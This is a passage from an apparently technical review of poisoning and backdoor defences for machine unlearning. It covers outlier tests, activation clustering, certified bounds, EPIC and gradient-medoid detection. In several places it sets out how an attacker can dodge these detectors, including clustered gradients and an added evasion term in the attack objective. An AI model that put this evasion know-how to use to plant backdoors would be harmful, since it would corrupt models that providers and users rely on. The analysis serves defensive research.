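Here $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest variance in any direction. With $\alpha=0$, the QUE score is the squared distance to the mean divided by the number of dimensions. As $\alpha$ grows, the QUE score approaches the spectral score. Dong and colleagues recommend $\alpha=4$. With that setting, if a class has variances of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 in three perpendicular directions, the weights on those directions are 59%, 39% and 2%. A malicious example 5 units from the mean along the second direction gets a spectral score of 0 and a QUE score of about 9.9.

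Dong and colleagues tested QUE on word embeddings and on CIFAR-10 pixels. In the image test, they divided the outliers into groups and set one pixel to the same value in every image in a group. With $\alpha=4$, QUE consistently beat the simpler scores. They whitened the pixels using about 5,000 fresh, clean images and did not design the outliers to escape detection.

The four scores that use the class mean assume that each class forms a single compact group. The nearest-neighbour score only needs each honest example to have others nearby. All five assume that malicious examples are few and lie apart from honest ones. They also assume that the attacker hasn't corrupted the feature extractor that turns examples into numbers, and that honest requests look typical.

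### Classes with more than one group

Take an invented class with examples at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 on a line. The mean is 6. A malicious example at 6 is at distance zero from the mean, while the genuine example at 0 is at distance 6. Any threshold low enough to catch the malicious example would flag all six genuine ones too. Mahalanobis distance divides every score by the standard deviation, about 5.1, which leaves the order unchanged. The spectral and QUE scores fail as well, because a line has only one direction and both reduce to the squared distance from the mean. (A medoid, being an actual member of the class, would at least lie inside one of the groups, at 2 or 10.)

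The nearest-neighbour score works in this case because the malicious example is 4 units from its nearest neighbour, while every genuine example is 1 unit from its own. But if the attacker adds a second malicious example at 6.1, each malicious example has a neighbour 0.1 away and scores as more normal than any genuine example. If the provider switches to the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, the attacker can add a third example.

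Real classes can easily have this shape. Pictures of airplanes might split into those in the sky and those on a runway. Activation clustering treats such a split as a sign of poison. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) describes the method as dividing each class's features into two clusters, on the hypothesis that poisoned and clean examples separate. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) removes any cluster that holds less than 35% of its class. If 70 of 100 genuine airplane pictures show the sky and 30 show a runway, and the clusters follow that division, the rule deletes all 30 runway pictures.

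Some data do fit the assumption. *QSentry* (2025) examined quantum neural networks, which classify an input by running a quantum circuit and measuring the result. It used silhouette scores, which are near 1 when an example sits well inside its own cluster and near 0 on the border between two. Clean examples scored high throughout, while backdoored ones fell to between 0.36 and 0.45 when they made up 1% of the data. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary image classifiers.

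Tran and colleagues' measurements show that even a clean class can vary a lot in several directions. For CIFAR-10 birds, the three largest singular values, which measure spread, were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. Adding poisoned airplanes raised the largest to 1,613. For cats, poisoned cars raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. Comparing the clean and poisoned values reveals the poison, but a provider who has only the poisoned data doesn't know the clean value.

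### Malicious examples that lie close to honest ones

An attacker can keep altered images as close to genuine ones as they like. If they move an image by at most $\delta$, its distances to the class mean and to any neighbour also change by at most $\delta$. Suppose the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image typically differ from the class mean by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The image is then about 11 from the mean, so an attack limited to a distance of 0.5 hardly affects its score. An outlier test on pixels is therefore almost useless against the small perturbations that Huang and colleagues used.

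For planted data, Tran and colleagues prove that the spectral score separates malicious from clean examples if

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the means of the clean and malicious examples, $\varepsilon$ is now the malicious share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With a 5% share, the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart. With 1%, they must be about 24 apart, and with ten examples in a class of 5,000, about 55.

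Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, and detection can succeed even when the condition is not met. But a small group must lie farther from the rest of the data to be detected through its variance, and small groups can be dangerous. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports that every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

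### Distances in many dimensions

Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose an honest example consists of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, each with variance 1. Its squared distance to the mean averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. If an attacker shifts a malicious example by 5 standard deviations in a single direction, its squared distance increases by 25 on average, regardless of $d$.

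In two dimensions, honest examples have an average squared distance of 2, so the shift, which adds 25, is obvious and the AUROC is 0.999. In 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, the average for honest examples is 3,072 and the standard deviation is about 78. An extra 25 is small compared with that variation, and the AUROC falls to 0.59. If the provider knew which direction to examine, the AUROC would still be nearly 1.

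Measuring the distance to an example's nearest neighbour doesn't help much either. Two honest examples are about 78 apart on average, and the nearest of 5,000 others is still about 75 away. Since every example is isolated, isolation is little reason for suspicion. The effect is less extreme in real pictures, because adjacent pixels resemble each other and the data vary in fewer independent ways.

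The spectral and QUE scores address this problem by pooling examples. If 5% of a class share the 5-unit shift, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 2.2, which a provider can detect with enough examples. Dong and colleagues likewise prefer such scores because individual outliers can look ordinary even when, as a group, they shift the mean. Pooling helps little when a request contains only a few examples.

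### Outliers in gradient space

Altered data may be easier to detect from its gradients, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the gradient. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared poisoned and clean gradients on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. In one set of experiments, they overlaid coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". In another, they added a white square to 1% of the pictures and labelled those pictures "coat". The poisoned gradients were longer on average than the clean ones and tended to point in different directions.

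For the overlaid pictures, Hong and colleagues found a greater difference in gradient length when they continued training a finished model than when they trained one from scratch. The finished model already fitted the clean pictures, so their gradients had become small. This is encouraging because a provider who receives an unlearning request also starts with a trained model. However, Hong and colleagues compared averages, which can differ even when many individual examples overlap. A genuine picture that the model fits poorly also has a long gradient. They advise against relying on sanitisation, since poison can work while closely resembling clean data, and prefer to limit how far any one gradient can move the model.

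The attacker can also control the length of the gradients. In a space with many dimensions, honest gradients may be nearly perpendicular to one another, so they reinforce each other very little. Ten thousand gradients of length 1 in random directions add up to a vector of length about 100. An attacker can produce a sum of the same length with 100 gradients of length 1 that all point the same way, so none of them has to be unusually long.

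Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves a theorem about linear and logistic regression when the defender clips long gradients or uses a robust average. If the model has at least $169H^2/P^2$ parameters, for $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned examples, the attacker can turn any model they choose into a stationary point, where training stops. With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, that threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. For linear regression, the attacker can draw the poisoned inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and change only the labels, so an outlier test on the inputs cannot tell them apart.

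The theorem assumes that honest inputs have no preferred direction, and for a model of that size it requires about 150 billion honest examples. It also applies to averaging rules, not detectors. It is relevant here because an attack can work through many gradients that point in the same direction, which no test of single examples measures.

### Poison placed in tight groups

Koh and colleagues designed attacks to pass outlier tests. Their defender removes the 5% of each class that looks most anomalous, then trains a linear classifier on what remains of the two classes. The five tests they tried were distance to the mean, the slab, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, training loss, and distance from the few directions that hold most of the data's variation. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data and knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure.

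One of their ideas was to put the poisoned examples very close together. This defeats the nearest-neighbour test because each poisoned example has others beside it. It also weakens the test based on training loss, because a model that fits one example in the group fits them all, which lowers the total loss more than fitting a single isolated example would. A tight group can also pull the main directions of variation towards itself, which reduces its distance from them.

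Koh and colleagues prove that concentrating poisoned examples in a few places needn't make them less harmful. If an attacker can produce a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression model with many different poisoned examples, they can produce the same model with copies of just two, one in each class. They assume that the set of examples that pass the filter is fixed and convex. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little noise to each copy.

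The distance-to-mean and slab tests are harder to fool this way, because 3% of the data can't move a class mean very far. To get past them, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples inside the permitted region. After each step, they move any example that has left the region back to the nearest permitted point.

The table gives test error for each dataset. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, Dogfish contains learned features of dog and fish pictures, Enron contains spam and non-spam emails, and IMDB contains film reviews. The Enron and IMDB figures are the best that Koh and colleagues report for their three attacks, while the other two come from only one attack.

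| Dataset | Training examples | Numbers per example | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

Error rose least on the dataset with the fewest numbers per example, which fits the argument about dimensions, but the four datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it. In experiments with the attack used for the first two rows, the nearest-neighbour test and the test based on directions of variation added almost no protection. The distance-to-the-mean test was essential, because without it the attacker could place poison arbitrarily far away. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the defences, so outlier tests do stop attacks that aren't designed to evade them.

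Unlike this defender, a provider handling unlearning requests can measure each submitted example against the retained data only, so that examples in the same request don't count as each other's neighbours. Altered examples then gain nothing from being close together. This doesn't help if the attacker planted a group earlier and asks to delete only part of it, because the rest remains in the retained data.

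### A guarantee for simple models

The same three researchers had published a more hopeful result a year earlier. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate a limit on the damage that any poison can do after passing a given filter. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of examples that pass, $D_c$ the $n$ clean examples, $L(\theta;D_c)$ their total loss, and $\varepsilon$ the amount of poison relative to the clean data. For any model $\theta$, they compute

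$$U(\theta)=\frac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

The first term is the average loss on clean data. The second is the amount of poison multiplied by the loss on the worst example that the filter lets through. If both terms are small for some model, no poison that passes the filter can push the trained model's loss on clean data above their sum.

Steinhardt and colleagues found that with the distance and slab filters, the limit on test error was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, even when the attacker added 30% poison. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%. But these results assumed that the defender knew the true class means. When the defender had to estimate them from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift the means and so move the region the filters accept. At 30% poison, error then reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. They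 could still certify that both datasets were safe with up to 5% poison.

The guarantee also requires a dataset large enough for training and test error to be close, a filter that doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model, and a convex loss, which rules out deep neural networks. Computing the limit takes clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a defence in advance, not for certifying a deployed system.

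The guarantee also assumes that training minimises the loss. Gradient ascent on a forget set raises the loss, so the guarantee does not cover a provider who unlearns that way. It could cover a provider who filters the retain set and then retrains a simple model on the rest, because any planted poison that the request would have exposed must also pass the filter.

### Learned features depend on the training data

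Tran and colleagues suggest that their method works because the network strengthens the backdoor's signal during training. The trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so the network learns to represent it strongly. Detection therefore relies on features that the attacker's data helped to shape. Altered data was never used in training, so there is no reason to expect the network to have strengthened whatever makes it harmful. A feature extractor trained elsewhere on trusted data would keep the attacker from influencing the features, but it would also lose the strengthening that makes planted triggers visible.

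Later attacks avoided leaving such a strong signal. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral score on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test flagged 135 images in each set. It caught none of the poisoned images in most sets and almost half in the best case. Random flagging would catch about 17 of the 100, so the poisoned images usually looked more typical than the clean ones. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) compared the scores of 500 backdoored and 5,000 clean examples and found no clear separation. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that, on condensed training sets, backdoored examples mostly had lower average scores than clean ones.

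These results are several years old, but a recent one is consistent with them. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the trigger to each input, so the malicious examples have less of a shared pattern to detect. On handwritten digits, its examples had a spectral score of 0.101, compared with 0.122 for a clean reference. The test was small, involved an unusual kind of model, and used the original spectral score rather than QUE.

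### Honest people with unusual data

Suppose a speech recogniser's training data include 95 speakers with one accent, all near 0 on some scale, and 5 with another, all near 10. The class mean is about 0.5, so a provider who flags the 5% of speakers farthest from it flags exactly these five. The fifth-nearest-neighbour score also singles them out, because each has only four others nearby. Activation clustering would discard them as a small cluster. An attacker could evade the nearest-neighbour test by planting a sixth example, but the five honest speakers cannot do this.

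People like these may have the most to gain from deletion. A model can often learn to handle a typical example from similar ones, so removing that example changes little. An isolated example has few similar ones, so the model is more likely to memorise it. If many people ask for deletion only after a model has reproduced their information, a disproportionate share of honest requests could come from people whom an outlier test flags. The false-alarm rate would then be higher than the rate measured on random training examples. The size of this effect is an open question, since the sanitisation experiments measured damage to the model and not harm to the people whose data the filter removed.

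Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee depends on clean outliers having little effect on the model. That assumption may be reasonable for a defender who cares only about overall accuracy. In unlearning, however, the outlier belongs to a person with a claim to have it removed, who may be making the request because the model depends on it.

Some removal rules produce false alarms by design. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) notes that the spectral method needs an upper limit on the number of malicious examples in advance, as does SPECTRE, a later method that applies QUE scores to whitened features. Both flag 1.5 times that limit, regardless of the data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that even when SPECTRE catches all the poison, it also removes half as many clean examples. With a limit of 250 and 250 poisoned images, that is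 125 clean images, and if no images are poisoned, all 375 flagged images are clean.

A provider could instead set the threshold using past requests that it has good reason to believe are honest. In the speech example, it would have to raise the distance threshold to at least 9.5 to accept the five speakers. It would then also accept any malicious example between −9 and 10.

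## Finding isolated examples with medoids in gradient space

The outlier tests described so far need a threshold for how far an example may lie from its class. A medoid test instead sorts the examples in each class into groups and flags any example that ends up in a group of its own, called an isolated medoid. A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the other members. The methods in this section run this test in gradient space.

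### EPIC

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) develops the idea as a defence against data poisoning, called EPIC (Effective Poison Identification). The attacker it defends against wants the trained model to mislabel one particular test image, the target, such as a certain bird as a dog. To do this, the attacker makes small changes to about 1% of the training images but leaves their labels correct.

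Training on an altered image with gradient $g$ changes the target's loss by about $-\eta\,g\cdot g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the target with the attacker's label, "dog". The attack works if this loss falls far enough, so Yang and colleagues argue that the average gradient of the altered images has to resemble $g_t$ throughout training.

Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of 500 poisoned images to find the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. The attack needed only 8% of the images when they trained a network from scratch, but around 90% when they trained only the last layer on top of fixed features. They attribute the difference to the gradient that the attacker has to match, which has many more dimensions when the whole network is trained.

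After a few epochs (passes through the training data), the gradients of these effective poisons resembled the target's gradient but differed from one another and from the rest of their class. The poisons were not the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and removing images by either measure mostly removed clean data.

Several gradients can resemble the same target without resembling each other. Suppose 40 gradients of length 1 each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $g_t$, and their remaining components are perpendicular to one another. Any two of them have a similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Averaging all 40 largely cancels the perpendicular components, so the average has a similarity of 0.89 with $g_t$. The attacker thus gets a good match from 40 examples that look unrelated.

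EPIC trains the network normally for 10 to 30 epochs so that the effective poisons have time to separate. It then chooses medoids in each class, typically 10% to 30% of the data, and assigns every other example to the nearest one. It deletes the isolated medoids, trains on the rest for a few epochs, and repeats the process because some poisons become isolated only later in training. EPIC uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer because computing it takes little more work than computing the loss itself.

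Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on CIFAR-10 against four existing attacks. Gradient Matching aligns the gradients of the altered images with the target's gradient. Sleeper Agent uses the same technique to install a backdoor. Feature Collision gives the altered images features like the target's, and Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with the altered images in feature space.

| Attack | What the defender trains | Attack success without EPIC | Attack success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
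|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | Whole network, from scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network, from scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Feature Collision | Last layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from a trained start | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

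Using more medoids makes the defence stricter but lowers accuracy. Against Gradient Matching, using 10% medoids gave an attack success rate of 2.3% and an accuracy of 92.5%. With 30%, the success rate fell to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. EPIC was also fast, with training taking between 1 hour 28 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 18 minutes without a defence.

Yang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the model's performance, though not about detection. If deleting the isolated medoids changes the overall gradient only slightly, the training loss stays close to what it would have been on the full data.

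Later tests found larger drops in accuracy. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), the defender trained a last layer on only 500 images, and the attacker could poison 14% of them. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to between 70% and 74% with 10% or 20% medoids, and to between 16% and 33% with 30%. Yang and colleagues had trained their last layers on the full CIFAR-10 training set, so they had far more clean images to spare. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning defences such as EPIC also delete genuine examples from minority groups, which in one case lowered accuracy on the worst-served group from 55% to 41%. *Vera Verto* (2024) describes an attack that makes an image classifier secretly perform a text task as well. EPIC lowered the attack's success rate, but it still worked in most cases.

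### An attack through correction requests

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to unlearning in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*. Their attacker poses as someone who contributed training data and asks the provider to correct some images instead of deleting them, perhaps claiming that they are noisy or reveal something private. For each image $x_p$, the attacker submits a change $\delta_p$, and the provider replaces the image with $\tilde x_p=x_p-\delta_p$ and keeps the same label. No colour value may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

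A membership check is of limited use here. It can confirm that the original was in the training set, but it can't verify the correction, which is supposed to differ from the original. SISA no longer protects against altered pixels either, because the provider retrains on the images the user sent.

With approximate unlearning, the provider can apply the correction in one step:

$$\theta_u=\theta^*-\tau\sum_p\big(\tilde g_p-g_p\big)$$

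$\theta^*$ and $\theta_u$ are the weights before and after the update, $\tau$ is the step size, and $g_p$ and $\tilde g_p$ are the gradients of the original and corrected images. The update combines gradient ascent on the originals with ordinary training on the corrections. A second-order version replaces $\tau$ with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

To choose the changes, the attacker simulates the update and minimises

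$$\max\Big(\max_{c\ne y_s}F^c(x_s;\theta_u)-F^{y_s}(x_s;\theta_u),\;-\beta\Big)$$

where $x_s$ is the target image, $y_s$ is the label that the attacker wants for it, and $F^c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$. The value is negative when the attacker's label has the highest score. The constant $\beta$ stops the attacker from spending further effort once that label leads by a comfortable margin. The attacker starts with random changes, adjusts them to lower this quantity, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Qian and colleagues repeated this 60 times for SISA and 180 times for approximate methods.

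On CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to make a ResNet-18 network label birds as dogs. When the attacker altered 6% of the training images, the attack succeeded 76% to 87% of the time against three approximate unlearning methods. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on two of the three. With 8% altered, an attacker who prepared the request on a different kind of network succeeded 43% to 93% of the time. However, these requests are large, since even 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set would be 2,000 images.

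The update formula explains why the corrections have to imitate the target. To first order, the loss on the target with the attacker's label changes by

$$-\tau\sum_p(\tilde g_p-g_p)\cdot g_s$$

where $g_s$ is the target's gradient under that label. The loss falls if the changes in gradient point, on balance, in the direction of $g_s$. A well-trained model has small gradients on most of its training images, so the corrected images have to supply most of this effect. Qian and colleagues state a stronger condition, that the average gradient of the corrected images approximately equals $g_s$ on the unlearned model. They infer that malicious corrections will have gradients unlike those of other examples in their class.

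### Choosing the medoids

Qian and colleagues apply all the requested corrections, then compute the gradient of every example in a class on the unlearned model. They choose $k$ medoids to minimise the total distance from each example to its nearest medoid. In their formulation, $\zeta_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is a medoid and 0 otherwise, and $\Xi_{ij}$ is 1 if example $j$ belongs to medoid $i$:

$$\min\sum_{i,j}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert\,\Xi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\ne j}\Xi_{ij}+\zeta_j=1,\quad \Xi_{ij}\le\zeta_i,\quad\sum_i\zeta_i=k$$

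The first constraint makes every example either a medoid or a member of exactly one medoid's group. The second lets examples join only medoids, and the third fixes the number of medoids.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Qian and colleagues build an initial set greedily, adding whichever example lowers the total most. They then try swapping each medoid with each non-medoid, make the best swap, and repeat until no swap lowers the total.

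Suppose that the six examples from the previous section, 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, are now honest gradients on a line, that a malicious correction has a gradient of 20, and that the provider wants three medoids. The greedy stage picks 10 first, because it has the smallest total distance to the others, 40. Adding 1 lowers the total to 15, and adding 20 lowers it to 5. The exchange stage then replaces 10 with 11, which brings the total to 4, and no further exchange lowers it. The medoids 1 and 11 each represent three examples. The medoid at 20 represents only itself, so the provider flags it.

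Real classes require far more comparisons. In Qian and colleagues' SISA experiment, each part of the training data held about 400 examples of each class, 160 of which served as medoids. That allows 160 × 240 = 38,400 possible exchanges, and evaluating every exchange on all 400 examples takes about 15 million calculations per round.

Qian and colleagues reduce this computation by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler looking for the best of many machines can try each a few times and soon stop playing the poor ones. Here, each possible exchange is a machine, and evaluating it on one randomly chosen example is a single play. The algorithm concentrates its calculations on the exchanges that look promising, and with high probability makes the same choices as the exhaustive version.

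The provider then unlearns the isolated medoids with an ordinary unlearning method. Liu and colleagues list the defence among those that act before unlearning, but it uses gradients measured on the unlearned model, so the provider must first carry out the request, at least on a copy of the model. The clustering also covers the whole class, so an isolated medoid may be a training example from someone who made no request.

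### Results

The table gives Qian and colleagues' main results. In the SISA experiment, they used 40% of CIFAR-10, divided it into five shards, and attacked three of them, enough to control the vote. They chose 40% of each class as medoids. The first-order experiment used a small network on Dogfish, a dataset of dog and fish features, with 20% medoids.

| Unlearning method | Training examples altered | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
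|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, CIFAR-10 | 4% | 52.5% | 0% | 62.9% | 74.2% |
| SISA, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| SISA, CIFAR-10 | 8% | 87.5% | 5.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| SISA, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| First-order, Dogfish | 4% | 65.0% | 0% | 88.6% | 82.7% |
| First-order, Dogfish | 6% | 77.5% | 0% | 88.3% | 82.4% |
| First-order, Dogfish | 8% | 97.5% | 0% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
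| First-order, Dogfish | 10% | 100% | 0% | 79.1% | 80.5% |

The defence stopped nearly all of these attacks. On Dogfish, a third method, which approximately reverses the original training steps, gave similar results, with attack success rates of at most 2.5% after the defence. On 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the defence reduced attack success rates from 54–63% to 0–5%. Qian and colleagues don't report accuracy for that test.

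Qian and colleagues write that the defence retains accuracy and even brings minor improvements. On Dogfish, this was true when the attacker altered 8% or 10% of the examples, because the attack had already damaged the model. For smaller requests, the defence lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Accuracy with the defence stayed between 80% and 83% for all request sizes, which suggests that the defence itself causes most of the loss. A provider might then lose accuracy even when every request is honest, but they did not run the defence on honest requests alone.

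The SISA figures are puzzling in the opposite direction, because accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points after the defence removed training data, whereas EPIC lowered accuracy when Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. It's hard to see how corrections of at most 3% per colour value, made to 4% of the images, could have lowered the undefended model's accuracy so much. Another difference in training may explain part of the gap. An accuracy figure from before the attack would help settle this, but Qian and colleagues don't give one.

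The success rates also come from few trials. Qian and colleagues targeted the first five images in the test set, and the standard errors in their table are consistent with 40 attempts per row. If there were 40, a rate of 2.5% means one success and 5% means two. Even if all 40 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Attempts on the same target are unlikely to be independent, because some images are much easier targets than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that, for airplanes, Gradient Matching succeeded 94% of the time on images predicted to be easy and 47% of the time on images predicted to be hard.

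Qian and colleagues don't report how many altered images the defence removed or how many honest examples it removed with them, which is the most serious omission for an operator. Without these counts, their results give no false-alarm rate or AUROC. They also don't compare the defence with the simpler policy of deleting any image a user wants corrected and ignoring the replacement. That policy would keep altered pixels out of the model without removing anyone else's data, but it would deny honest users the corrections they asked for and still let an attacker choose which genuine images to remove.

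### Honest examples that end up alone

An honest example with an unusual gradient also becomes an isolated medoid. If the number line holds the six ordinary examples and an honest one at 30, the best three medoids are 1, 11 and 30, so the provider flags the honest example.

The result is worse if the malicious example at 20 is also present, because three medoids can't cover both unusual examples separately. Placing the third medoid at 30 gives a total distance of 13, while placing it at 20 gives 14. The provider chooses 30, so it flags the honest user and assigns the malicious example to one of the ordinary groups. With four medoids, it would flag both examples.

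Using too many medoids can make the provider flag honest examples. Suppose the provider uses three medoids on only the six ordinary examples. Two medoids are enough for the two groups, so the third splits one group into a pair and a single example. The provider then flags the single example, even though it is honest and not unusual. A medoid test has no distance threshold, but the number of medoids serves much the same purpose, and the right number depends on how many groups and unusual examples the class contains.

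When 40% of a class are medoids, each group has only 2.5 members on average, including the medoid, so some honest examples are likely to end up alone. In the SISA experiment, each class had 160 medoids and about 240 other members. If those members had joined medoids at random, about 36 medoids, or 9% of the class, would have been alone. An attacker who alters 4% of the images alters about 16 per class, so the provider could remove more than twice as many honest examples as malicious ones even if it caught every malicious one.

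Real gradients don't join medoids at random, so the true number could be higher. Images the model fits well have gradients close to zero, so a few medoids can represent them. The algorithm can lower the total distance most by placing the remaining medoids on images the model fits poorly, whose gradients are large and scattered. If 300 of the 400 examples in a class had gradients near zero and the other 100 had gradients far from one another, 160 medoids would be enough to give each of those 100 its own group.

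Qian and colleagues designed the defence to unlearn flagged images, which does little direct harm to an honest owner. Their results don't support using it to reject requests.

### Deletion requests

Qian and colleagues state that their attack extends easily to complete deletion, but all their experiments with the defence involve corrections. The defence searches the training data as it stands after the request, so the provider can find and unlearn a corrected image but not a deleted one, which is no longer in the data.

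A provider could instead place the submitted images among the retained examples of their class and look for isolated medoids before unlearning anything. This would be a new test and would need a different argument, because under gradient ascent the submitted gradients have to point away from the target's gradient, instead of matching it, to lower the loss on the target with the attacker's label. They might still be unusual for their class, but Qian and colleagues' experiments don't show whether they would be.

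Attacks on overall accuracy may be harder to find this way. Huang and colleagues' attacker wants to raise the loss on the whole retain set, so the submitted gradients need to point in roughly the same direction as the average gradient of honest examples. Their direction would then look typical, and they wouldn't need to be long because they all point the same way.

An attacker might avoid detection by choosing genuine training examples that lie well inside a group. Condensed data, which packs the information from many images into a few harmless-looking ones, might also go undetected. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) tested such data against several poisoning detectors but not against gradient medoids.

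The test also requires the gradients of every example in the class, so the provider has to keep the training data. A server that keeps none, like the one Hu and colleagues studied, could not run it. A provider that does keep the data can defend deletion requests against altered uploads more simply, by looking up the stored original.

### Evasion by clustered gradients

Qian and colleagues conclude that a provider protected by their defence need not worry about attackers with clever algorithms for choosing requests. Their experiments don't test this, because they vary the dataset and the largest permitted pixel change, from 4/255 to 32/255, but never use an attacker who takes the defence into account. Their theorem doesn't support the claim either, because it limits how far malicious corrections can change the overall gradient under second-order unlearning and does not involve medoids.

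An attacker can get around the defence by submitting more than one correction with similar gradients. On the number line, if the attacker submits three corrections with gradients at 19, 20 and 21, the best medoids are 1, 11 and 20. The medoid at 20 represents all three corrections, so they all pass. Two would be enough, since a medoid that represents even one other example is not isolated. The attacker in Koh and colleagues' work used the same tactic against nearest-neighbour tests.

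In practice, the attacker could add a penalty to the quantity they already minimise. If $\Psi$ is the original attack loss, the new objective would be

$$\min_\delta\;\Psi(\delta)+\lambda\sum_p\min_{q\ne p}\lVert\tilde g_p-\tilde g_q\rVert$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about evasion. The added term draws each altered image towards its nearest altered neighbour in gradient space. The two must also share a class, because the provider clusters each class separately. They have to be close enough that the provider wouldn't gain much by giving each its own medoid. A second medoid saves only the distance between them, so if that is less than a medoid would save elsewhere, the pair stays together.

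This need not work against the attacker's main goal. Qian and colleagues expect altered images to stand out because they imitate the target, but gradients that imitated it perfectly would all be identical and would form a group. In the earlier example, gradients with a similarity of 0.3 to the target had a similarity of 0.09 to one another. If their similarity to the target rises to 0.9, their similarity to one another rises to 0.81. Altered images are therefore isolated only if their gradients match the target imperfectly, each in a different way.

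Yang and colleagues argued that evasion would be difficult. To evade EPIC, an attacker has to keep the poisons close together in gradient space throughout training. They say optimising for this would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack. They add that starting from similar images doesn't produce clusters, because small differences between images can lead to very different gradients. They also found in experiments that clusters don't form by accident. When they trained only the last layer, most of the poisons were effective and had a much smaller gradient to match, yet these poisons still became isolated.

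But these experiments used existing attacks, none of which tried to form clusters. An attacker might form them by choosing starting images whose gradients cluster, a method Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

Evading EPIC may not be as difficult in unlearning, either. With SISA, the provider retrains the affected shards, so the attacker has to anticipate many training steps. But a first-order update changes the weights only once, and if the provider then clusters the gradients once, the attacker needs the altered images' gradients to be close together on only one model. An attacker who knows the weights already simulates that model to design the request. The extra calculation involves differentiating gradients with respect to pixels, which Huang and colleagues' attack already does with a moderate amount of computation.

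An attacker who can plan ahead could also contribute several almost identical photographs before training, then request the same correction to each. Exact copies with the same change would have the same gradient. A provider could remove exact duplicates, but it would have more trouble removing photographs taken a fraction of a second apart. The attacker could then adjust the correction to each of these photographs slightly to make their gradients more similar.

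A provider could respond by measuring the size of gradients instead of their isolation. For models trained across many users' devices, *FedMUA* (2025) proposes detecting unusually large gradient updates and shrinking them. Putting gradients in a cluster wouldn't help an attacker avoid this defence, because it doesn't make them smaller, but spreading the same total effect over many smaller updates might help.

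There appears to be no published test of Qian and colleagues' defence against an attacker who designs requests to evade it, and Liu and colleagues' survey mentions none. The evasion described here is therefore a prediction, and a real attacker might find that keeping the gradients together weakens the attack too much. A test would have to measure both the share of altered images that pass the defence and the attack's success afterwards.

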